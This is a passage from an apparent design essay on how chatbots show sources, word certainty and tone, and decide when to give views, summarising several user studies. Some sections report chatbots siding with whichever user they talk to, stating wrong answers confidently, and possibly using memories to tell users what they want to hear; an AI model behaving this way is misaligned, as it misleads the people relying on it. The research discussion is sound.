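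Putting a link after each sentence leaves users fewer sources to check for each claim, and all nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined placed references within the text. But one sentence can contain several claims. The magnesium sentence has three links at the end, and a reader might think that the health service endorses the tablets. If each link followed the words it supports, the reader could see that the claim "safe for most adults" comes only from the company selling magnesium. Users would have no more text to read, and they wouldn't need to open two pages that don't address the claim.

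Some claims come from a calculation instead of a page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a design for chatbots that analyse records of what visitors do on a website. Users hover over a claim to see the steps of the analysis and their results. They can then look for a mistake in the method, which would not be easy with only a link to the raw data.

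*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an even more detailed display. The software splits an answer about scientific papers into individual claims and looks for matching claims in the papers. Users can see which claims have support, which have none and what relevant material the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used this display for one editing task and, for another, a simpler one that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence.

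The detailed display lowered the researchers' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. It did not measurably change how much they edited the model's draft. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the averages were 0.73 with the simpler display and 0.75 with the detailed one. They also found the detailed display less usable (4.48 against 5.05).

More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about twenty minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question. An experiment with 26 people could have missed a modest change in editing. Measuring edits also misses any check that finds no error, because the user leaves the sentence unchanged. The experiment still gives designers a reason not to assume that more sceptical users will check more.

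*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a way to reduce that work. Users start with one claim and see coloured marks for evidence that supports or contradicts it. They can then open short excerpts, with notes on how each one relates to the claim, and from each excerpt open the passage in the original document. In the magnesium answer, the display could mark the health service's advice as contradicting the claim, so the man would learn that the sources disagree without opening any of them. This works only if the software classifies the passages correctly, and a wrong label could discourage him from reading the page where he would discover the error.

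### What users see before they click

The systems that Ouyang and Narechania compared in July 2025 presented sources in different ways. Besides references in the text, six had a sidebar, five put sources at the foot of the answer and two put them at the top. Seven showed a preview when users moved the mouse over a reference. Claude always gave ten references, and DeepSeek gave about two. The researchers also scored 1,517 references for qualities such as authority and accuracy. ChatGPT and Claude did best, with 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan did worst, with 11.65. These products have since changed, but the range of designs raises the question of which ones get people to use the sources.

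Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu tested four ways of showing sources in two experiments. In each, Americans used a chatbot to research a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) had 394 participants and included a group that saw no sources. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) had 372 participants, who had to cite at least four sources in their essays.

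| Display | What users see | Times the mouse passed over source details, per person (2025) | Times a person read a source (2026) | Total reading time (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Numbers in the text and a closed list of sources | 3.8 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | Details that appear when the mouse is over a number | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | All the details at the end of the answer | 26.7 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
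| Sidebar | Details beside the sentence that cites them | 24.0 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

Users moved the mouse far more over the displays that always show source details, but this is weak evidence of attention because the pointer can easily cross a large card on its way to something else. People read sources most often with the collapsible list, possibly because its numbers give so little information about the sources. Hover cards let people see a source's title, website and a snippet of text without leaving the sentence, and people who had them read the fewest sources. Hover cards are therefore good for spotting an unsuitable website, but a reader who stops at the snippet can miss the context.

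Having a reason to use the sources seems to have mattered more than how they were displayed. In the first experiment, people with the collapsible list clicked on sources 0.85 times on average, and those with hover cards 0.32 times. In the second, participants had to cite sources, and they read them an average of 4.5 times with the list and 1.2 times with hover cards. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and slightly different measures. Essays in all four groups of the second experiment contained about the same number of citations, between five and six.

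When the chatbot's answers contained many citations, essays by people with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking than essays by people with the collapsible list, but with few citations they scored lower. The published estimates suggest that the two groups' scores were equal at roughly 18 citations per conversation, and the average conversation had about 26. However, a language model scored the essays, and the number of citations depended partly on what people asked. People whose questions brought up more sources may also have written differently.

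Visible sources may also persuade people. In the first experiment, people with the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the policy they had researched than people who saw no sources. The estimated effect shrank as citations increased, but that trend wasn't statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the sidebar persuades people when a conversation has two dozen citations. When there were few citations, people with the sidebar reported learning less than those without sources, and this difference faded as the number of citations grew. If a sidebar makes an answer more convincing, which pages it lists also matters more.

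A quoted excerpt makes checking even easier, since users can compare the source's words with the answer's without leaving the page. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used boxes of evidence that people could open beside an AI system's verdict on a claim, partly to keep them from being distracted by other websites. Outside an experiment, keeping people on the page is also a drawback, because the system has chosen the excerpt and readers have to leave the page to find out what it left out. An excerpt containing "safe for most adults" would confirm the magnesium answer, but the man would also need to see who published the page, when, and that the publisher sells magnesium.

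All of these designs work less well on phones. A small screen doesn't have room for a sidebar, and most phone users have no mouse to hover with. Chapekis and colleagues point out that a phone may show none of the sources for a Google overview until the user taps "Show more". Designers should therefore put the most important information about a source, such as "a company that sells magnesium says", in the sentence itself.

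### Marking what has no source

Three of the twelve statements in the streetlight answer have no link, and chatbots usually don't mark such statements. Some users notice when a whole answer has no links, and 29 of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had decided against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. A single sentence without a link is much easier to overlook when the sentences around it have links.

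A chatbot could mark these sentences, but one label would not fit all three. The claim about neighbouring towns may be true, and a source may exist. The remark about the savings and the verdict on the council are judgements, for which a source could show only that somebody else agrees. A clearer display would treat them differently:

- "Two neighbouring towns do the same" would carry the label "no source found".
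- "The savings are impressive" and "The council made the right choice" would carry the label "chatbot's own judgement".
- "The town is as safe as it was before" already has a link, so neither label applies. The sentence should name the councillor who said it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether labels like these help readers recognise a sentence as the chatbot's own judgement. The closest evidence comes from displays that mark unsupported claims. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested one such display, which lowered trust without changing how much people edited. They tested the marks only together with the display's other features, so the effect of the marks alone is unknown.

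*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested a notice about a whole answer. Crowd workers compared a good answer with a weaker one and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with one of three kinds of explanation: a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note on what the answer covered and missed. In the first two kinds, the weaker answer had no sources and carried a notice saying so, such as "The response has no traceable origin".

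The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the explanations and in 165 afterwards. In 69 comparisons, they switched their preference from the weaker answer to the better one. Links from each statement produced the most switches (27), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on coverage (19).

This suggests people pay attention to a plain notice, but the evidence is limited. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The answer with the notice was also always the worse one. Outside the experiment, an answer with no sources may be correct, and the study can't show how often the notice would lead people to reject a correct answer. Some workers also said they didn't care about sources for subjective questions. Readers like them might ignore "no source found" beside a verdict on the streetlights, which is another reason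 to label the verdict as a judgement.

Software can apply some labels more reliably than others. "No source found" describes the result of a search, which a developer can check. "From the chatbot's training" describes how the model produced the sentence, and citations are a poor guide to that. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a "citation-influence gap", in which every citation in an answer passes an audit even though uncited material also shaped the text. Abbas and colleagues showed that models also attached citations to claims from their training. "Chatbot's own judgement" is hard to apply because software would have to separate judgements from facts, which the journalists in the EBU study often found difficult even with the sources open.

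Unlabelled sentences could also mislead readers. If three sentences in a twelve-sentence answer are labelled "no source found", readers may assume that someone has verified the other nine. But labelling every uncited sentence would teach people to ignore the label, because it would appear even on obvious statements, such as that electricity costs money. A cautious first version would label only verdicts, recommendations and uncited facts that could change the user's decision.

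Researchers could compare labels by using the same streetlight test to check whether readers know who made each claim. One group would see the answer unchanged, another would see "no source found" on all three uncited statements, and a third would see separate labels for facts and judgements. The test should also include both true and false uncited factual claims, to show whether the labels help readers tell them apart or only make readers more suspicious.

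## Wording certainty, judgement and tone

A label beside a sentence, such as "chatbot's own judgement", is easily lost when somebody copies the answer into an email, but wording that shows whose claim it is stays in the sentence. The magnesium answer begins "Magnesium may modestly improve sleep for some people". The "may" could mean that the reviewers had a low opinion of the trials, that the chatbot wasn't sure it had understood the review, or that the tablets work for some people and not for others. Each meaning would give the man a different reason to hesitate, and he can't tell which one applies.

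### Reports, inferences and views

Readers can often tell from the first few words of a sentence what kind of statement is coming. The table compares four common openings.

| Opening | What it suggests | How a reader could check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial found" | A report of one study's result | Open the study | A small, weak trial sounds like settled knowledge |
| "Most sources say" | An inference from the pages the chatbot read | Count the pages and search for others that disagree | The chatbot read only three pages, or ten that copied one another |
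| "I think" | A view, or a fact the chatbot isn't sure of | Ask for the reasons | The view belongs to a source that the chatbot doesn't name |
| "It is unclear" | A report that the evidence doesn't settle the question | Search for a clear answer | A clear answer exists, but the chatbot didn't find it |

"Most sources say" is easy to misread as a finding reported in a source. The chatbot has generalised from whatever its searches returned, and the claim about most sources may not appear in any of them. "Two of the three pages I found say" sounds less impressive but is much easier to check.

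"I think" can express uncertainty about a fact, as in "I think the scheme began in March 2024", where the date can be checked in the council notice. It can also introduce a judgement that no page could settle, as in "I think the council made the right choice". A chatbot could distinguish the two by writing "I haven't confirmed this" about the date and "in my view" about the council's choice.

The magnesium answer could be rewritten along these lines:

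"A 2025 review of five small trials found that people over 65 fell asleep about ten minutes sooner with magnesium, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. You are younger than the people in those trials, so the result may not apply to you. The national health service advises against magnesium for sleep, on a page last revised in 2018, and warns people with kidney disease not to take it. The only page I found that calls it safe for most adults is from a company that sells it. I think the benefit is too small to be worth the money."

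The first sentence reports a finding and what the reviewers thought of it. The word "so" marks the next sentence as an inference from that evidence. The answer then attributes the advice against magnesium to the health service, and the claim of safety to a company that sells the tablets. Only the last sentence gives the chatbot's own view, and the man could ignore it without losing any of the evidence.

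The new answer is about four times as long as the original. If it has to fit on a phone screen, the chatbot could cut the ten minutes and the year 2018 before cutting who said what.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

"It's not clear" describes the state of the evidence, while "I'm not sure" describes the chatbot's own knowledge of it. If a chatbot fails to find a well-known drug dose, it could honestly write that it isn't sure of the dose, but it would be wrong to write that the dose is unclear.

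*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt in an experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

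This is evidence that first-person doubt works, but weaker evidence that it works better than impersonal doubt, because two similar results can differ in whether they reach significance. If there is a real difference, one explanation is that people read "it's not clear" as a comment on medicine and "I'm not sure" as a warning about the specific answer.

The participants could also consult other sources. *The Decision to Verify*, which builds on the experiment, notes that those who searched the web did better, but that people with the AI still gave fewer correct answers overall than people without it. Hedging therefore reduced a problem that the AI's answers had helped to cause.

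Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also recommends that designers test any attempt to reduce over-reliance with their own users, because such attempts can backfire. Using "I" may encourage people to think the chatbot has a mind. "This answer may be wrong" would express doubt without an "I", but Kim and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether it would work as well. The doubt probably needs to concern a particular answer, since the general notice about ChatAI's data sources barely changed what people thought of ChatAI.

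### How far people rely on each phrase

Another experiment from the same period measured how people responded to individual phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected expressions of certainty and doubt that language models had produced in 2023 and showed them to 25 Americans as the openings of replies from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for obscure capital cities, such as Palau's. For each question, participants decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

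| Opening of Marvin's reply | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "It's extremely likely it's" | 80% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so the gap between "I am sure" and "I'm sure" is one person. Marvin's replies also stopped before the name of the city, so people could judge only the phrase. In ordinary use they would see the answer and perhaps some links, and could judge how plausible they looked. The percentages therefore rank the phrases roughly, but they are weak evidence of how often people rely on a real chatbot that uses them.

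People relied on replies that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, such as those opening with "The answer is", 86% of the time, compared with 89% for confident replies. A chatbot that leaves out its doubts may therefore sound nearly as certain as one that says it is sure. Unless the prompt encouraged them to express certainty or doubt, the 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested did so in only about 5% of their answers.

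Training may have discouraged chatbots from hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores replies during training in place of human raters. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters whose choices trained it also tended to prefer unhedged text. A model trained on their choices could learn to avoid hedging even when it should hedge, though the raters may have been right about many of the individual answers, since a hedge on a correct answer adds nothing.

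### What people take "confidence" to mean

Chatbots can also show their certainty outside the sentence, with a confidence indicator such as "High confidence" or "85%". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied these indicators through interviews, a survey and an experiment. The study came out in October 2026, but its data are from March to June 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

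The eight people they interviewed were Americans aged 16 to 29. Each looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. All of them thought it would help to know how confident the chatbot was, but they understood "confidence" in several ways:

- the probability that the answer is right
- the proportion of the answer that is right
- how much of the answer comes from the source it cites
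- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85%" as a probability should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who takes it as a proportion will look for the bad part of a mostly good answer. One woman took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had "double-checked", and said she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview, so explaining the number once in a help page probably won't be enough.

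In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, and 59% said the same about everyday questions such as recipes. But few asked for a confidence rating, which was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common. About 95% said they checked some answers but not all, though people may remember checking more than they did.

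In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one conversation. In it, the chatbot gave a right or wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with confidence expressed in the text. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

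People rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence, at 3.77 against 3.62 out of 5. Among the same participants, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. A randomly assigned confidence marker therefore raised an answer's accuracy rating as much as being correct did. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a drug at five times the usual dose.

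Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, chatbots with labels got the highest trust ratings and those with percentages the lowest. The differences were small, and ratings were often no different from those given by people who saw no indicator.

All participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The differences between types of indicator disappeared, while the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to almost two standard deviations. People who have just learned the correct answer no longer need a clue to it, so this result doesn't show that indicators are useless to chatbot users with real questions, who have nobody to reveal the answer. A better test would be whether an indicator helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This experiment couldn't test that, because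 the indicators carried no information about accuracy and the researchers measured how people rated the chatbot rather than whether they relied on its answers.

After the answer was revealed, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence marker and 0.41 points among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious indicators may be safer. That seems plausible, and one person they interviewed said a confident mistake would probably make him stop using AI. But people who saw high confidence tended to rate the chatbot more favourably at first, so part of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point.

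The answers about the drug got the lowest trust ratings whichever indicator accompanied them. This may be because people are more careful about health or because every medical answer, unlike the others, ended by telling the reader to consult a professional, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The version that expressed confidence in words got the highest average rating for giving people enough information to judge accuracy (3.50, compared with 3.34 for the bubble). Its wording included "Plant experts agree", a phrase that appeared above both the correct advice and the incorrect advice to water the plant every day. In a real product, that phrase would be a factual claim about plant experts and would need a source.

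### A warm tone and the decision to check

Tone can change how people respond to an answer without changing what the answer claims. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, including which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, suggested an answer to each question, and about half of its suggestions were right.

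One group had a neutral chatbot, and the other had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memories.

Whether people checked an answer seemed to depend more on habit than on the question. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answer. When asked afterwards, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, such as when something sounded wrong, but only 54 had visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people could also check with AI tools.

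People's general trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other websites or AI tools, and more likely to send follow-up messages to the chatbot that had answered them. People also visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. The researchers measured trust at the end, however, so people's experience with the six questions could have influenced it.

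Warmth did not predict checking or significantly affect how many questions people got right, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). *The Decision to Verify* treats this as evidence that warmth nudges people towards a chatbot's answer when sources conflict.

Warmth's estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The results therefore don't show that warmth is especially persuasive when the chatbot is wrong. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people slightly more likely to agree in general, but even that is uncertain because the combined result also missed significance (p = 0.077). The two chatbots also differed fairly little in perceived warmth (people rated the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66), so a colder comparison chatbot might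 have produced a larger effect.

People who knew more about AI didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at weighing what they found. People who tended to consult other AI tools also got more questions right, while visiting ordinary websites made no measurable difference. But individuals did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so this isn't strong evidence for checking one chatbot with another. People who use several tools may already be better at this kind of question.

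A chatbot can be both friendly and honest. Praise like "Amazing question!" gives the reader no information about the answer, so a cautious designer could drop it from factual replies and keep the warmth for conversations where someone needs encouragement.

### Whether hedges match accuracy

Wording that makes users cautious helps them only if it appears in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges 25 of the 100. Its users reject every hedged answer and accept the rest. If the chatbot hedges at random, users reject about 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and about 80% of the answers they accept are right, the same share as if they had accepted everything. If the hedged answers include all 20 wrong ones, users reject only 5 right answers, and every answer they accept is right.

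| | Hedges placed at random | Hedges that follow the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers hedged | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong answers hedged | 5 | 15 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 60 of 75 (80%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |

The random hedges make users reject 20 good answers, and the answers they accept are no more reliable than before. Both chatbots sound equally modest, so users would struggle to tell them apart.

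Users can quickly learn to use reliable hedges. In a further part of the experiment with Marvin, Zhou and colleagues gave people 50 questions with feedback after each one. When Marvin sounded sure only if it was right, people correctly decided whether to rely on it 97% of the time. False confidence reduced accuracy for longer than needless hedging did. When five wrong answers among the first 20 sounded sure, accuracy fell to 76% in those rounds and recovered only to 86%, although Marvin's wording was now reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, accuracy fell to 66% but then rose to 98%. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, so real users may learn less well.

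Zhou and colleagues prompted models from 2023 to express their certainty when answering four-option multiple-choice questions. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the wording was some guide to accuracy but not a reliable one.

More recent models also use hedges inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They allowed that a model could use "probably" for a different level of confidence than a person would, since its hedges would still be informative if it used them consistently.

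To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times, and another model counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ new answers)

If two of ten new answers contradicted a sentence, for example, its confidence would be 0.8. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

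For most models, these averages were close together, so readers learned little more from a stronger phrase than from a weaker one. The averages also varied between sets of questions, so a reader who had learned how much to trust "probably" in a chatbot's answers about history might misjudge it in answers about medicine.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across the question sets, but mainly because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Whether these models hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge they use.

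This method measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time and score as fully confident. For most models, though, the confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate. The correlation reached 0.70 for one small model but was only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test included no Claude models, and companies have released newer models since.

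*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists mean probabilities for phrases that GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. The mean is 0.71 for "I think" and 0.65 for "I'm confident", the reverse of the order most people would expect.

Developers can prompt a model to hedge more faithfully. One prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) has the model answer, reflect on how sure it is, and revise the wording to match. Such prompts can bring a model's hedges closer to the way people read them, but when Liu and Cohan tried one in this style on four models, the average confidence behind different phrases became even more similar.

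A company can choose which hedges its chatbot uses instead of leaving the choice to the model. It could check a few hundred of the chatbot's answers and count how often those with each phrase were right. If answers with "probably" and "I think" were right equally often, the company could replace both with a single phrase and publish that phrase's error rate for each subject. It would need to repeat the check regularly, because the rates could change with every new model.

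### Marking doubtful passages in long answers

A single confidence level is of little use for a thirty-sentence answer in which three statements may be wrong. Some tools therefore mark individual passages. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which colouring text by its estimated accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. Readers need to know what is doubtful about a passage, or they may distrust anything highlighted.

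Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a tool that marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages in an answer and lists them in order of priority. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. The tool can also mark two statements that seem to conflict. In an early interview, one reader had wondered why an answer said something "had already been observed in 1054" but was first detected in 1968.

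For most passages, the priority score is 1 minus the estimated probability that the claim is supported. A statistical model estimates this probability from signals recorded while the language model was writing. The researchers developed it with 7,059 passages that another language model had labelled using web searches.

Eighteen students used U-Lens for one long answer and, for another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. For each answer, they could make up to five checks before handing the text to an imaginary teammate.

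| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without errors (of five) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements about the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (out of 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

The difference in correct judgements wasn't statistically significant, although an experiment with 18 people could easily have missed a real improvement. Students using U-Lens almost always checked passages that contained an error, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the passages they checked. U-Lens saved them time by directing them to the right sentence, but they still had to find good evidence and understand it.

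The students took the main action the tool recommended in only 43 of 90 checks. Several used its explanations to write better questions for a search or another model. Thirteen said it drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace.

Six people worried that they would read only what the tool had marked. One said of an unmarked sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A tool like this could reserve one of the user's five checks for an unmarked sentence chosen at random. A single check would rarely find an error, but developers could use the results from many users to estimate how much the tool was missing.

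## Deciding when a chatbot should give a view

The rewritten magnesium answer ended with "I think the benefit is too small to be worth the money." The wording is honest because it marks the judgement as the chatbot's own. A designer still has to decide whether the chatbot should give that opinion. The man may not have asked for it, and the chatbot has no information about how much he values ten minutes of sleep.

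### Sorting the question first

No single rule works for every question, so it helps to sort them before choosing one.

| Kind of question | Example | What an honest answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | When was Claude Shannon born? | The answer, stated plainly, and a source |
| Uncertain fact | Does magnesium help people fall asleep? | The best estimate, the strength of the evidence, and what nobody has studied |
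| Practical recommendation | Should I try it? | A suggestion, the reasons for it, and the facts about the user that would change it |
| Contested value | Should towns turn off streetlights to save money? | The agreed facts, the main positions in words their holders would accept, and the values that divide them |

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sorts questions in a similar way. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow the strongest evidence on factual questions, chat casually about tastes such as anchovy ice cream, and explain the laws, norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions without taking a stance. Questions about fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should answer that slavery is wrong.

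A chatbot does harm when it treats a settled question as open to debate or a disputed claim as settled. One of OpenAI's examples is "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?", where the right answer is yes and a paragraph about differing perspectives is a mistake. Copilot made the opposite mistake when it presented the White House's account of its tariffs as fact.

Many questions have parts that call for different treatment. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" depends on what his government has done, what the word means, and how bad a government has to be to deserve it. A chatbot can report what the government has done, with sources, and explain what the word means. Only the third part calls for a policy on opinions, and an answer that doesn't separate the three will probably get the easier parts wrong too.

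Practical recommendations are the hardest cases to decide. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to "should I buy Acme stock?", the chatbot declines to give direct advice but explains that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks, and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. In the bad reply, it only mentions the user's goals and risk tolerance. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, OpenAI's bad example begins "Honestly? Yes.", while in the good one the chatbot helps the user think through the decision.

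That caution makes sense for a question about a break-up but very little sense for one about a restaurant. Often a chatbot can avoid the difficulty by making its advice conditional. "If falling asleep ten minutes sooner wouldn't be worth the price to you, skip the tablets" gives the man advice he can act on and lets him decide what the benefit is worth. Conditional advice doesn't solve the problem when the question is what a whole town should do, because the people affected want different things.

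### Withholding a view

On questions of contested values, the most common policy is to set out the positions without saying which is better. One reason is that a chatbot that leans slightly in one direction can influence millions of people, many of whom think they are looking something up, whereas a friend who tells you how to vote influences only one. Judges and civil servants accept similar limits because they serve people who disagree with one another. OpenAI also treats forming opinions as part of a person's autonomy, and writes that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

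A chatbot can withhold its view and still discuss the subject. OpenAI counts a refusal to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, because refusing favours whatever people already believe. The model should present the strongest arguments for each position. It should also write a one-sided case if a user asks for one, such as an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys.

The main objection is that a chatbot can express a view without stating it. OpenAI's model answer on whether to tax the wealthy more shows how easily this happens. The chatbot begins with the benefits, mostly in its own voice, saying that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" that governments can use to improve people's lives. It then describes the costs as things that "may" happen or that "opponents suggest". Perhaps the difference is fair, since the revenue is more certain than the effect on investment.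 But readers cannot tell whether the wording reflects the evidence or a preference, and the answer has no sources to check.

OpenAI also asks the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict, since a popular belief may be poorly supported. Evidence alone also can't settle some questions, such as how much a fair tax system should take from the rich. Somebody has to decide how to combine the two criteria and in which country to measure acceptance.

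OpenAI gives "I don't have any opinions on that" as an acceptable answer to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" Whether or not a model has views in any deep sense, several models in Nogueira and colleagues' test took the same side of an issue when talking to users who disagreed with each other. Such a model would be more honest if it declined to give a view without denying that it leans one way.

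### Giving a labelled view when asked

*Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic's essay on how it trains its models, notes that models pick up leanings during training whether or not anybody intends it. It argues that teaching a model to deny having opinions only when asked therefore makes it seem more objective than it is. Training it towards the political middle doesn't solve the problem, since the middle is also a position. At the time, Anthropic preferred a model that was open about its leanings and open to other views.

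If the chatbot labels its view, the resident who asks about the streetlights can see which sentence is the verdict, ask for the reasons behind it, and reject it while keeping the facts. A labelled view also answers the question. Someone who asks "What do you think?" and gets four balanced paragraphs may suspect that the chatbot is hiding something, as one of Seymour and colleagues' students suspected of Copilot.

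The usual worry about a chatbot giving its view is that it will unduly influence users, and a label may do little to prevent this. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by a language model. Participants saw a label attributing the message to an AI, a label attributing it to a human policy expert, or no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. Those labels identified the author, whereas "This is my opinion" marks a statement as opinion. That might work better, but designers shouldn't count on it.

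There is a second problem, which I find more serious than the first for today's weaker models.

A view is only worth labelling as the chatbot's if the chatbot would give it whatever the user's own opinion. Many of the answers in Nogueira and colleagues' test sided with the user. Adding "in my view" to such an answer would be false, because the chatbot would be repeating the user's view. A company that wants to offer labelled views should first check that they stay the same when the user's opinion changes.

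### Returning sources and leaving the judgement to the reader

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, who study information retrieval and computational linguistics, would give the system an even smaller role. Their paper *Situating Search* (2022) responds to a proposal by Google researchers to replace the list of results with answers from a language model. Shah and Bender argue that besides looking for answers, people search to find out what there is to know, refine a vague question, and learn which sources to believe. A single synthesised answer removes that work, along with the chance to get better at it.

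The argument for showing sources without a summary is strong when the question is contested. A resident who sees that one page is from the council, another from the local newspaper and a third from a campaign group learns who the parties are before reading what they wrote. Because the chatbot writes no summary, it also cannot slant the answer through its wording.

A chatbot that only lists sources can still convey a hidden view, since something has to choose the pages and their order. The larger objection is that reading sources takes time and few users open them. If users have to read four documents to get an answer, many will see only the titles. Those who can't read the pages easily, because of their language, eyesight or schooling, lose the most. Shah and Bender could fairly reply that people have fewer reasons to practise reading sources when a machine always does it for them.

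### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI replaced the 2025 text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and support for people's ability to choose for themselves. Objectivity remains a strong default. A Taiwanese report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like.

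That last rule matters more now because the revision also includes guidance on how the model should learn people's preferences from conversations and memories, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A chatbot that remembers a user's complaints about the council could use them to choose a more relevant example, or just as easily to choose the side the user wants to hear.

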